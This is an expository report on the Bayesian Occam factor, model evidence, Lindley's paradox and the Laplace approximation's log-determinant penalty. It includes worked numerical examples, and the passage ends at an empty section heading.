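# The Occam factor and the log-determinant penalty in Bayesian model selection and PAC-Bayes bounds

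## Models, priors, evidence and Gaussian volume

Bayesian model selection ranks models by the probability each one gave to the data before anyone saw them. A flexible model can fit almost any data set, yet it often ranks below a rigid one because it spreads its probability over many data sets, leaving less for the one observed. The Occam factor measures this loss. When the uncertainty about a model's parameters is Gaussian (a bell curve with as many dimensions as there are parameters), part of the loss is the logarithm of a determinant. The same log determinant appears in PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which are guarantees from learning theory about a trained predictor's error on new data.

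### Bayes' rule for parameters and for models

A model M has a vector w of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and assigns a probability P(D | w, M) to every possible data set D for each setting of w. With D fixed at the observed data, this probability is a function of w alone, called the likelihood. A model also includes a prior, P(w | M), which is a probability distribution over the parameters before the data are observed. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay treated two models with the same equations but different priors as different models.

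Bayes' rule for the parameters within one model is

P(w | D, M) = P(D | w, M) P(w | M) / P(D | M).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in. The denominator does not depend on w, so anyone who only wants to fit the model can ignore it. It is nonetheless the central quantity here. Its name is the evidence, and it is an integral:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | w, M) P(w | M) dw.

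The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Many statisticians call it the "marginal likelihood", and *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020), a review of ways to compute it, treats the two terms as synonyms. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that the evidence integrates over the parameters rather than maximizing over them. Maximizing would favor whichever model has the best single setting of w, however small a share of the prior that setting had.

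Bayes' rule applies again with whole models in the place of parameters: P(M | D) is proportional to P(D | M) P(M). For two models the constant of proportionality cancels, which leaves

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)].

The ratio of two models' evidences is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds, so if the models were equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor alone ranks them.

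MacKay's *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) compares two models of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 by counting parameter settings. Under the first model, the sequence starts at any whole number from −50 to 50 and repeatedly adds a fixed whole number from the same range. Exactly one of the 101 × 101 equally probable settings yields the data, so the evidence is about 0.0001. Under the second, each number x leads to the next through a cubic rule, cx³ + dx² + e, whose coefficients are fractions with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. The coefficients −1/11, 9/11 and 23/11 reproduce the data exactly, but their prior probability is tiny, and the evidence is 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Both models can fit the four numbers without error, yet the evidence favors the arithmetic progression by forty million to one. Other prior ranges would change that ratio, but hardly which model it favors.

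The prior odds do matter in some cases. MacKay (1992) discusses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, under which the data had to be exactly what occurred. Its evidence is as high as possible. But it belongs to an immense family of equally specific hypotheses, one for each possible data set, and the prior probability must be divided among them, so Sure Thing has a negligible posterior.

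There is a second reason to rank by evidence, and it does not require either model to be true. For data points t₁, …, tₙ that arrive in order, the log evidence splits into a sum,

log P(D | M) = log P(t₁ | M) + log P(t₂ | t₁, M) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, M).

Each term scores a forecast of the next point from the earlier ones. Kass and Raftery point out that the log Bayes factor is therefore the difference between two models' total forecast scores. Early forecasts count as much as later ones, even when the model had little information beyond its prior. Leave-one-out cross-validation, a common alternative, averages only terms like the last one, which score a forecast of one point from all the others.

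Comparing models by their evidence requires a prior that integrates to one. Suppose a parameter has a constant prior density c over the whole real line. The posterior can still be sensible, because c cancels from Bayes' rule for the parameters. But the evidence is proportional to c, which is arbitrary, so comparing it with another model's evidence is meaningless.

### Nats and losses

Evidences are usually tiny, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms, which are measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability, and equals 1.44 bits. A ratio of forty million to one is 17.5 nats. Kass and Raftery suggest calling a Bayes factor of 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong and above 150 very strong, with boundaries near 1, 3 and 5 nats. These are conventions, and others draw the lines a little differently. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling*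 (2026), which presents a method for computing evidences, treats a gap of about 2 nats as a strong comparison and an error of 1 nat as the point where an approximation starts to affect decisions. That 1-nat threshold is useful for judging any approximate formula.

In machine learning, the loss of a parameter setting on one data point is minus the log of the probability it assigns to that point. The training loss, L̂(w), is the average loss over the n points used for fitting, so the likelihood for independent points is exp(−n L̂(w)). The test loss, L(w), is the expected loss on a new point from the same source. Learning theorists also use other losses, such as the fraction of images a classifier gets wrong, which are less closely related to likelihood.

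### Width, curvature and the determinant

In one dimension, the negative log of a Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ is (w − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its second derivative, the curvature, is 1/σ², so higher curvature means a narrower Gaussian. For example, a curvature of 100 means a standard deviation of 0.1.

With several parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian. An exercise in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* provides an example with three data points (x, t) at (−8, 8), (−2, 10) and (6, 11). The model is a straight line, t = w₀ + w₁x, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the intercept w₀ and slope w₁ each have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² = 1. Apart from a constant, each point adds ½(t − w₀ − w₁x)² to the negative log likelihood. The second derivatives of this term are 1 for the intercept, x² for the slope and x for the mixed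 derivative. Summing over the three points gives a Hessian H with rows (3, −4) and (−4, 104). The prior has curvature 1/τ² in every direction, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry, so the posterior curvature is A = H + I/τ², with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 105).

The log posterior is exactly quadratic here, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ = A⁻¹. The rows of Σ are (105, 4)/404 and (4, 4)/404. The intercept has a standard deviation of 0.51 and the slope has one of 0.10, with a correlation ρ of 0.20. A does not depend on the heights t of the data points, so the heights affect the posterior's mean but not its width.

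A linear map L with LLᵀ = Σ transforms a standard Gaussian, whose contours are spheres, into a Gaussian with covariance Σ, whose contours are ellipsoids. The map multiplies every volume by |det L| = √(det Σ), so det Σ is proportional to the squared volume inside a given contour. Statisticians have long used this determinant to measure spread. Samuel Wilks proposed it as a single number for the scatter of many variables, as Sengupta recounts in *Generalized Variance*.

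In two dimensions the bulk is an ellipse. Penn State's *Multivariate Normal Distribution*, a set of course notes, gives the determinant as σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²), so correlation between the parameters shrinks the area even if each keeps its own width. For the straight line, the posterior determinant is 1/404. The contour (w − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ) = 5.99 encloses 95% of the probability and has area 5.99π√(det Σ). The prior's contour is a circle of area 18.8, and the posterior's is an ellipse of area 0.94, smaller by a factor of √404, or 20.1. The value 5.99 cancels from the ratio, so a 50% contour would give the same factor.

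The eigenvalues of A give the same answer. They are 105.2 and 3.84, the curvatures along the two axes of the ellipse. The standard deviations along those axes are the inverse square roots, 0.098 and 0.51, and their product is 1/20.1. Most of the shrinkage is along one direction, close to the slope axis, because the widely spaced x values determine the slope well.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy puts this volume on a logarithmic scale. For a density p it is −∫ p(w) log p(w) dw. In 1948 Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed that a uniform density over a region of volume v has entropy log v, the most that any density confined to that region can have. For a Gaussian, minus the log density is ½ log det(2πΣ) + ½(w − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ). The quadratic form has expected value d, the number of parameters, so the entropy is

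½ log det(2πΣ) + d/2 = ½ log det(2πeΣ).

Its exponential acts as an effective volume. In two dimensions, an ellipse of that area around the mean holds 93% of the probability.

In the straight-line example, the prior has an entropy of 2.84 nats and the posterior has −0.16 nats. Entropy can be negative for a continuous quantity because, as Shannon noted, it depends on the coordinates and is zero for a uniform distribution over one unit of volume. Changing the units of x so that the slope is ten times larger would raise both entropies by log 10. Their difference would remain 3.00 nats, the log of the 20.1-fold shrinkage from prior to posterior.

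The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions directly. For densities q and p, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* defines it by the integral

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)] dw,

the expected log ratio of the densities when w comes from q. It is never negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, the expected value of log(p/q) under q is at most the expected value of p/q − 1, and this is at most zero. Only if q and p agree does the divergence vanish. A change of coordinates rescales both densities alike and leaves it unchanged.

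The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Let p be uniform over a region of volume V and q uniform over a smaller region of volume v inside it. Then log(q/p) equals log(V/v) everywhere in the smaller region, so KL(q‖p) = log(V/v). KL(p‖q) is infinite, because p gives probability to places where q gives none. Penalties on a posterior put the posterior first and the prior second.

### Notation

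Throughout this report, the Hessian H is a sum over the data, not an average, so the curvature of the training loss is H/n when the loss is the negative log likelihood. The inverse temperature β, a term from statistical physics, is a parameter of distributions proportional to P(w | M) exp(−β L̂(w)). A larger β gives the training loss more weight relative to the prior, and β = n gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

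| Symbol | Meaning | Straight-line example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of data points | 3 |
| d | number of parameters | 2 |
| H | Hessian of the negative log likelihood, summed over the data, at the fitted parameters | rows (3, −4) and (−4, 104) |
| λᵢ | eigenvalues of H | 104.2 and 2.84 |
| τ² | prior variance of each parameter | 1 |
| A = H + I/τ² | posterior precision, the inverse of the posterior covariance | rows (4, −4) and (−4, 105) |
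| β | inverse temperature, the weight on training loss against KL divergence | 3 for ordinary Bayes |

A volume ratio, a log determinant and a KL term all penalize a posterior for being narrower than its prior, and the question is how far they are the same penalty. In the straight-line example, the log of the area ratio and the log-determinant penalty, ½ log det(I + τ²H), both equal 3.00 nats. But the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 29.2 nats, mostly because the data moved the intercept more than seven prior standard deviations from zero.

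## The Occam factor as a ratio of volumes, 1939 to 1992

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys used the volume ratio in a 1935 paper and explained it in a 1939 book on probability, before it was called the Occam factor. He wanted to know when two sets of measurements show a real difference. Most scientists called a difference significant once it exceeded some fixed multiple of its standard error, and Jeffreys found the choice of multiple arbitrary.

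### Jeffreys and the less remarkable coincidence

Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, gave probability ½ to the hypothesis of no difference and spread the other half evenly over a range of possible differences, of length W and centered on zero. Suppose the observed difference is a, with a standard error s much smaller than W. The posterior odds in favor of no difference are then close to

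[W / (√(2π) s)] × exp(−a²/2s²).

The exponential measures how poorly a difference of zero fits the data. The factor in front compares the range the prior allowed with the range the data leave open, which is about 2.5 standard errors wide. This factor grows as s shrinks, so with more precise measurements it takes a difference of more standard errors to overturn the hypothesis of no difference. For proportions in two equal-sized samples, Jeffreys's table implies a break-even point of about 1.6 standard errors with 40 observations in each sample, and about 3.2 with 100,000.

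The second edition of Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability*, from 1948, explains the ratio in terms of coincidences. Suppose the estimate of a new parameter lies within one standard error, s, of zero. This is unsurprising if the parameter really is zero, but if it could have been anywhere in a range of length W, the probability of an estimate so close to zero was only 2s/W. Suppose instead that the estimate lies many standard errors away. That would be a very improbable error if the parameter is zero, but no more improbable than any other value if it is not. In each case, Jeffreys wrote, "we adopt the less remarkable coincidence".

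The argument depends on the lump of prior probability at zero. A prior that is smooth everywhere gives the exact value zero no probability, so no data could support it. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2008), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, count this lump among the major advances of Jeffreys's book. Jeffreys may owe part of the idea to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whose work potentially spurred the development of the Bayes factor, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015).

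### Best fit times width

*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) points out that Jeffreys's book only implies the link between this ratio and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) traces how others made the link explicit. In 1979 Jaynes compared a model with a version that had one extra parameter, and found that Bayes' rule generally favors the smaller model if that model can already fit the data. In 1988 Stephen Gull wrote the evidence as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an Occam factor. This product is exact because the Occam factor is defined as the evidence divided by the best-fit likelihood. The factor cannot exceed 1, because the evidence is the average of the likelihood over the prior, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

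MacKay then gave an approximation that makes the factor easy to calculate. The evidence is the area under the curve P(D | w, M) P(w | M). If the curve has one narrow peak, at the most probable value w_MP, its area is roughly the height of the peak times its width Δw:

P(D | M) ≈ P(D | w_MP, M) × P(w_MP | M) Δw.

A flat prior over a range of length W has density 1/W, so this becomes

evidence ≈ best-fit likelihood × Δw/W.

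The Occam factor is the posterior width divided by the prior width. For a Gaussian peak with standard deviation s, the posterior width is √(2π) s, since multiplying this by the peak's height gives the area under it. The Occam factor is then the inverse of Jeffreys's leading factor. If the prior is also Gaussian, with standard deviation τ and a center close to the peak, the factors of √(2π) cancel, leaving s/τ. With several parameters, the widths become volumes, and a determinant gives the volume.

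A simple example shows the size of the effect. The average of 100 observations, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, is 0.3. The null model fixes the true mean w at 0, while the other model gives w a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The standard error is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the average is three standard errors from zero, and a conventional test would reject the null model with a p-value of 0.003.

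Moving w from 0 to 0.3 raises the log likelihood by ½ × 3² = 4.5 nats, which multiplies the likelihood by 90. The Occam factor is 0.1/10 = 0.01, which lowers the log evidence by 4.6 nats. The odds for the free mean are therefore 90 × 0.01 = 0.90, slightly in favor of the null model. With a prior standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the Occam factor is about 0.1 and the odds are 8.6 to 1 in favor of the free mean.

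MacKay interprets the Occam factor as the amount by which the model's hypothesis space collapses when the data arrive. A factor of 0.01 means that 1% of the previously plausible parameter values remain plausible. Equivalently, the free-mean model consists of about 100 submodels, each with its own narrow range for the mean, and only one remains plausible. The factor therefore penalizes fine-tuning, because a model that fits only if its parameter has a very precise value has many submodels that fail.

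Submodels are easiest to count when the parameters are discrete. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* describes a picture of a tree with part of a box visible on either side of the trunk. There could be one box behind the tree, or two boxes with the same height and color. If there are 20 distinguishable heights and 16 colors, two boxes match in both only once in 320 cases. Their inner edges must also be hidden behind the trunk, which lowers the probability by two more factors of about 2. The picture therefore favors one box by roughly 1000 to 1, although two boxes would explain it just as well.

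MacKay interprets the logarithm of the factor as the information gained about the parameter, which is 4.6 nats in the example with the wide prior. This equals the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior if both are flat. For Gaussians the two are only approximately equal, and the KL divergence here is 4.1 nats. Fowlie shows that the log evidence is exactly the log likelihood averaged over the posterior, minus this KL divergence. The average is half a nat below the peak log likelihood, which accounts for the difference.

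### Predictions in data space

Comparing the probability densities that the two models assign to the average of the 100 observations gives the same odds without using a posterior width. The average is sufficient because nothing else in the data distinguishes the models. Under the null model, it has a Gaussian distribution around 0 with standard deviation 0.1. Under the free-mean model, prior uncertainty adds to the noise, so the variance is τ² + 1/n and the standard deviation is just over 10. At the observed value of 0.3, the density is 0.0443 under the null model and 0.0399 under the free-mean model. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.90 again.

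The null model has the higher density for averages between about −0.303 and 0.303, and the free-mean model has the higher density everywhere else. MacKay sketched this comparison with all possible data sets along the horizontal axis and one curve for each model. Every curve encloses an area of 1, so the wide curve of a flexible model is lower than the narrow curve of a rigid one. If the data fall where both curves have appreciable height, the rigid model usually has the higher density.

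Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, replaced the sketch with a calculation. Their data consist of nine points on a three-by-three grid, each with one of two labels, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible data sets. They compared four models, one of which has no parameters and gives every data set a probability of 1/512. The other three are logistic regressions, in which the log odds of a label are a weighted sum. The first uses only the horizontal coordinate, the second uses both coordinates, and the third adds a constant. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10. They estimated each model's evidence by averaging the likelihood over 100 million draws from the prior.

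The results support MacKay's explanation. When a vertical line separates the two labels, the model with a single weight does best. For one such data set, some settings of the three-parameter model fit better than any setting of the two-parameter model, yet the two-parameter model has the higher evidence. The three-parameter model does best when all nine labels are the same, because only a constant term can produce that pattern reliably.

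But the curves are less orderly than in the sketch. The two most probable data sets under the three-parameter model are among the least probable under the two smaller regressions, so the data sets cannot be put in a single order from simple to complex. The model without parameters has the highest evidence for a large share of the 512 data sets, and Murray and Ghahramani argue that it is in some sense a complex model, because it treats so many kinds of data alike. They also describe another model without parameters, which gives probability 1/8 to each of eight chosen data sets and would have higher evidence than the other four models on any of those eight. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how widely a model spreads its predictions.

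The width of the prior alone does not determine how widely a model spreads its probability over data sets. In the example of the unknown mean, a wider prior makes the predictions vaguer, while in the logistic regressions, a wide prior concentrates the probability on data sets with a clean dividing line, because large weights produce sharp boundaries between the labels. Narrowing the prior would make the logistic regressions more like the uniform model.

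### Lindley's paradox

The main objection to the Occam factor is that it depends on the width of the prior. In the example, the odds fell from 8.6 to 0.90 when the prior became ten times wider, although the data did not change. In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley drew attention to a related conflict between Bayesian and conventional tests. If the estimate stays a fixed number of standard errors from zero while the sample grows, the p-value does not change, but the Bayes factor in favor of the null model grows without limit. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that this holds for almost any choice of prior.

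Other authors emphasize the width of the prior. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, describe the paradox as the tendency of the null model's posterior probability to approach 1 as the prior variance goes to infinity. For a Gaussian prior, both versions follow from one formula. With an estimate t standard errors from zero, the odds for the free mean are

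(1 + nτ²)^(−½) × exp[½t² × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)].

The sample size and the prior variance appear only as the product nτ², so a prior ten times wider has the same effect as a hundred times more data. The table gives the odds for the free mean when the average is always three standard errors from zero.

| Prior standard deviation | 100 observations, average 0.3 | 10,000 observations, average 0.03 | 1,000,000 observations, average 0.003 |
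|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.0090 | 0.00090 |

Jeffreys knew about both effects. *Theory of Probability* notes that the break-even number of standard errors rises with the sample size, roughly as √(log n), and treats growing support for a true null hypothesis as satisfactory. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) discusses the reply that there is no paradox because a p-value and a Bayes factor are different quantities and need not agree. It treats this reply as trivial but the word "paradox" as apt, because the scaling with sample size still needs an explanation.

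The conflict arises partly because the effect shrinks across the columns of the table. With a million observations, an average of 0.003 is three standard errors from zero but very close to zero on the scale of a prior with standard deviation 1. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the conflict to using an exact null value in place of a small range of acceptable values. If "zero" means "within 0.01 of zero", then the null model holds for the data in the last column, and the conventional test has detected a difference too small to matter.

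If the effect does not shrink, more data soon clearly favor the free mean. Suppose another 100 observations leave the average at 0.3. The gain in fit doubles to 9 nats, while the penalty from the Occam factor grows by only 0.35 nats. Even with a prior standard deviation of 10, the odds for the free mean rise from 0.90 to 57.

MacKay's answer to the dependence on prior width is that each width defines a different model, so the data can compare them. In the example, the data favor a prior standard deviation of 1 over one of 10 by 9.5 to 1. One can also average over widths instead of choosing one. If the five widths in the table are equally probable beforehand, the odds for the free mean with 100 observations are 3.5. Adding a sixth width of 1000 lowers them only to 2.9, whereas changing the width from 100 to 1000 in a single model would lower its odds tenfold. One can also use the data to find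 the best width, but no Gaussian prior centered on zero gives odds above 18 here, which is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.003 may suggest.

Such a comparison requires a prior of finite width. Jeffreys saw in 1935 that if the range of possible differences is effectively infinite, no number of observations could establish a difference. In *Theory of Probability* he concluded that a uniform prior over the whole line would make the Bayes factor for the null infinite. Robert and colleagues correct "infinite" to "undefined", because such a prior contains an arbitrary constant.

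Jeffreys's remedy was to argue that if someone has seriously proposed that a parameter is zero, it is probably not enormous. For the mean of Gaussian data, he used a Cauchy prior, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, and set its width to the noise in one observation. In the example, this gives odds of about 6.5 for the free mean. But Robert and colleagues point out that this width is also arbitrary and affects the result. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) instead constructs priors that express complete indifference to the sample size, so the Bayes factor no longer depends on it. The paper describes this as a partial remedy.

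These replies explain where the prior width comes from and how to handle uncertainty about it, but the width can still affect the result. Jeffreys thought it would seldom matter much in practice, because it enters the result only through its logarithm. A tenfold error in the width changes the log evidence by 2.3 nats. That is unimportant if the fit improves by 50 nats, but in the running example it determines which model is preferred.

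### What the factor justifies about simplicity

A preference for simplicity can enter Bayes' rule through the prior odds between models or through the evidence. Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch used the prior odds in 1921, when they gave simpler laws higher prior probabilities. MacKay gives models equal prior probabilities and relies on the evidence alone. He mentions a study of ancient stone circles by Patrick and Wallace that used both. It based prior probabilities on the lengths of computer programs that decode the data, which MacKay calls a second sort of Occam's razor.

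Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis, under which the data had to be exactly what occurred, shows why the evidence alone is not enough to choose a model. It has no adjustable parameters, so no Occam factor reduces its evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. The Sure Thing hypothesis for that sequence has evidence 1. A model in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable, has evidence 1/11. But there are 1,024 possible sequences, each with its own Sure Thing hypothesis. If together these hypotheses have the same prior probability as the unknown-bias model, split equally among them, then after the ten heads the unknown-bias model is about 93 times as probable as the Sure Thing hypothesis for that sequence.

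In this calculation the penalty of 1/1,024 is part of the prior odds. If one instead treats all 1,024 hypotheses as a single model with the sequence as its parameter, the penalty becomes an Occam factor, because only one of the 1,024 submodels fits the data. The total penalty is the same, but whether it counts as prior bias or as an Occam factor depends on what one treats as a single model.

The prior odds remain a weak point. *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015) objects that Occam's razor gives no constructive way to derive a model's prior probability. Robert and colleagues add that Jeffreys never made clear what the simplest law is, and that the Bayes factor with equal prior probabilities only partly implements the razor. They accept MacKay's claim that simple models tend to win when several fit equally well, apart from some counterexamples among models with unlimited numbers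 of parameters.

The Occam factor does not justify a preference for fewer parameters as such. *Occam's Razor* (Rasmussen and Ghahramani, 2000) gives examples in which very large models do well under Bayes' rule, and reconciles them with the razor by measuring the complexity of the functions a model produces instead of the machinery that produces them. The factor also does not include computing time, which, according to MacKay, may affect a decision but does not make a model less plausible.

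Fowlie illustrates the point with a falling ball, the case Jeffreys used to introduce the problem of simplicity. The usual law makes distance a quadratic function of time, but infinitely many longer formulas fit any finite set of measurements equally well. Fowlie compares the quadratic law with one that adds a cubic term, using four measurements. With a prior standard deviation of 50 m/s³ for the cubic coefficient, the measurements favor the quadratic law by about 120 to 1. The third measurement alone contributes a factor of about 18, because the first two largely fix the quadratic law's two parameters but leave the cubic law free to vary.

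If the prior instead restricts the cubic coefficient to values far below 1 m/s³, the two laws make almost the same predictions. The Bayes factor is then close to 1, and the extra parameter brings almost no penalty, as in the top left cell of the table. A physicist might use this narrow prior when she suspects a tiny drift in the strength of gravity and a wide one for the fall of a fluttering sheet of paper, but neither choice follows from a general preference for simplicity.

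Fowlie's larger aim is to defend fine-tuning arguments in physics, which treat a theory as less plausible if its parameters need very precise values to match observation. The standard example is the mass of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force. This mass is about 100 GeV in energy units, while the Planck scale, where gravity becomes strong, is about 10¹⁸ GeV. In the first of Fowlie's two simplified models, the squared mass equals μ², where μ is an unknown parameter. In the second, it equals the squared Planck scale minus μ², so the two terms must nearly cancel to give the observed mass.

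Both models can reproduce the observed mass exactly, but a given proportional range of masses corresponds to a range of μ about 10³² times narrower in the second model. If both models use the same prior for μ, and it gives equal probability to equal ratios, the Bayes factor favors the first model by about 10³². To remove the second model's penalty, one would have to spread the first model's prior over about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude, or concentrate the second model's prior very tightly around the one value that reproduces the observed mass.

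The physicist James Wells objects that such arguments make sense only if some random process selected the parameters of nature. Sabine Hossenfelder argues that a probability distribution over parameters gives a theory unnecessary structure that Occam's razor should remove. Fowlie replies that the probabilities describe a physicist's uncertainty about μ and are not part of the theory, so they require neither a random process nor other universes. This answers both objections, but the less finely tuned theory still need not be the more probable one. Fowlie grants that a physicist could have reason to consider the first model 10³² times less plausible at the outset, and the observed mass would then leave the two models about equally probable.

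## How the Laplace approximation gives a log determinant

MacKay needed the volume under a peak to extend "height times width" to many parameters. The Laplace approximation, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and curvature there. The exact formula for the volume under a Gaussian contains a determinant.

### From the peak to the determinant

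Let f(w) = log P(D | w, M) + log P(w | M), the log of likelihood times prior. The evidence is the integral of exp f(w). Near the most probable parameters w_MP, a Taylor expansion to second order gives

f(w) ≈ f(w_MP) + gᵀ(w − w_MP) − ½(w − w_MP)ᵀA(w − w_MP).

Here g is the gradient, which is zero at a smooth peak, and A is minus the matrix of second derivatives of f. Writing u for w − w_MP leaves

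P(D | M) ≈ exp f(w_MP) × ∫ exp(−½uᵀAu) du.

Rotating the axes to the eigenvectors of A changes no volumes and turns the exponent into a sum, −½Σaᵢuᵢ², where the aᵢ are the eigenvalues of A. The integral then splits into d one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2π/aᵢ). Their product is (2π)^(d/2) det(A)^(−½), because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Therefore

P(D | M) ≈ P(D | w_MP, M) × P(w_MP | M) (2π)^(d/2) det(A)^(−½).

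Everything after the first factor is MacKay's Occam factor for several parameters. For small models, comparison takes little extra computation because fitting a model and computing its error bars already gives w_MP and A. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* notes that the determinant of a dense matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. This rules out calculating it directly for a large neural network.

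### Distance and lost volume

A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ² has density (2πτ²)^(−d/2) exp(−|w_MP|²/2τ²) at the peak. The powers of 2π cancel. Since A = H + I/τ², the remaining factor τ^(−d) det(A)^(−½) equals det(I + τ²H)^(−½), and taking logs gives

−log(Occam factor) ≈ |w_MP|²/2τ² + ½ log det(I + τ²H).

The first penalty is for the distance between the fitted parameters and the prior mean. The second, the log-determinant penalty, is for the reduction in volume from prior to posterior.

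In the straight-line example, the most probable intercept and slope are 7.36 and 0.11, and the log likelihood there is −12.45. With τ² = 1, the distance subtracts 27.08 nats and the lost volume subtracts 3.00, so the log evidence is −42.53. A direct calculation gives the same value, since under the model the three heights have a joint Gaussian distribution whose log density at the observed heights is −42.53.

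Widening the prior to τ² = 100 raises the volume penalty to 7.45 nats, but it lowers the distance penalty to 0.49 nats and improves the fit, so the log evidence rises to −10.87. In the earlier example of the unknown mean, the wider prior gave a lower log evidence because the estimate was already close to zero.

### Sharp and flat directions

The eigenvalues of I + τ²H are 1 + τ²λᵢ, so the penalty is a sum over directions in parameter space:

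½ log det(I + τ²H) = ½ Σ log(1 + τ²λᵢ).

Along each eigenvector of H, the posterior standard deviation is τ/√(1 + τ²λᵢ). Each term is therefore the log of the prior width divided by the posterior width. Consider a model with three directions:

| τ²λ | Posterior width as a fraction of prior width | Cost in nats | Extra cost if λ doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.347 |
| 100 | 0.0995 | 2.308 | 0.344 |
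| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The total penalty is 6.918 nats, a 1,010-fold loss of volume. The third direction contributes almost nothing because the data hardly narrow it. When τ²λ is small, a direction adds only about τ²λ/2 to the penalty, but a thousand directions like the third would together add 5.0 nats.

For a sharp direction, the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters. Doubling the curvature narrows the posterior by a factor of √2 and adds about ½ log 2, or 0.347 nats, to the penalty, whether τ²λ started at 100 or at 10,000. A parameter with 100 times the curvature of another sharp one therefore adds only 2.3 nats more. A rough estimate of one large eigenvalue causes little error, but if 1,000 sharp curvatures are all wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the error is about 347 nats.

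The fraction τ²λ/(1 + τ²λ) measures how sharp a direction is, and its sum over directions is the effective number of parameters. For matrices too large to handle directly, *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* (2026) estimates the sum of log eigenvalues as the trace of a matrix logarithm.

### Exact cases and shrinking errors

The approximation is exact if f is quadratic everywhere. With any number of data points, f is quadratic for a model whose output is linear in its parameters, with Gaussian noise of known variance and a Gaussian prior. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* tests the approximation on a supernova model, where it integrates out up to 25,600 parameters with Gaussian posteriors. The error in the log evidence never exceeded 0.06 nats.

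In other models the error usually shrinks as data accumulate. Every derivative of f grows roughly in proportion to n, while the peak's width shrinks like 1/√n. About 1/√n from the peak, the third-order term of the Taylor expansion is of order n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n, and the fourth-order term is of order 1/n. The third-order term has opposite signs on opposite sides of the peak, so its first-order effect cancels, leaving a relative error of order 1/n. As a rough guide, Kass and Raftery consider fewer than 5d observations worrying and more than 20d enough for most familiar problems with a reasonably good parameterization.

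Chan and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling*, measured the Laplace approximation's error for four time-series models, most of them models of financial returns with drifting volatility. They integrated out the volatility numerically, which left three or four parameters, few enough to calculate the evidence almost exactly. The approximation understated the log evidence by at most 0.33 nats with 500 observations, 0.09 with 4,000 and 0.05 with 8,000, all well below the 1-nat threshold.

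They also added the next term of the expansion. For a single parameter, with a = −f″ at the peak, it is

Δ = f⁗/(8a²) + 5(f‴)²/(24a³).

The first part corrects for tails heavier or lighter than a Gaussian's, and the second for skewness. Adding the multi-parameter version to the log evidence removed 64% to 88% of the error at 500 observations and 94% to 99% at 8,000. Chan and Zhang take about 2Δ² as the likely remaining error, where Δ is the size of the correction, and distrust the expansion once Δ exceeds 1.

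These results are for a handful of parameters. If d grows with n, having many observations per parameter may not be enough. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, show that the error in the log evidence is of order d²/n for the plain approximation, d³/n² with one correction and d⁴/n³ with two. With 10,000 parameters and a million observations, there are 100 observations per parameter, well above Kass and Raftery's guide, yet d²/n is 100. One correction reduces the order of the error to 1, and two reduce it to 0.01, ignoring constants that depend on the model. Further corrections can keep the approximation accurate for larger d, as long as d is small compared with n. Beyond that, the posterior does not concentrate around its peak, so derivatives at the peak cannot determine the integral.

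### Boundaries, skewness and several peaks

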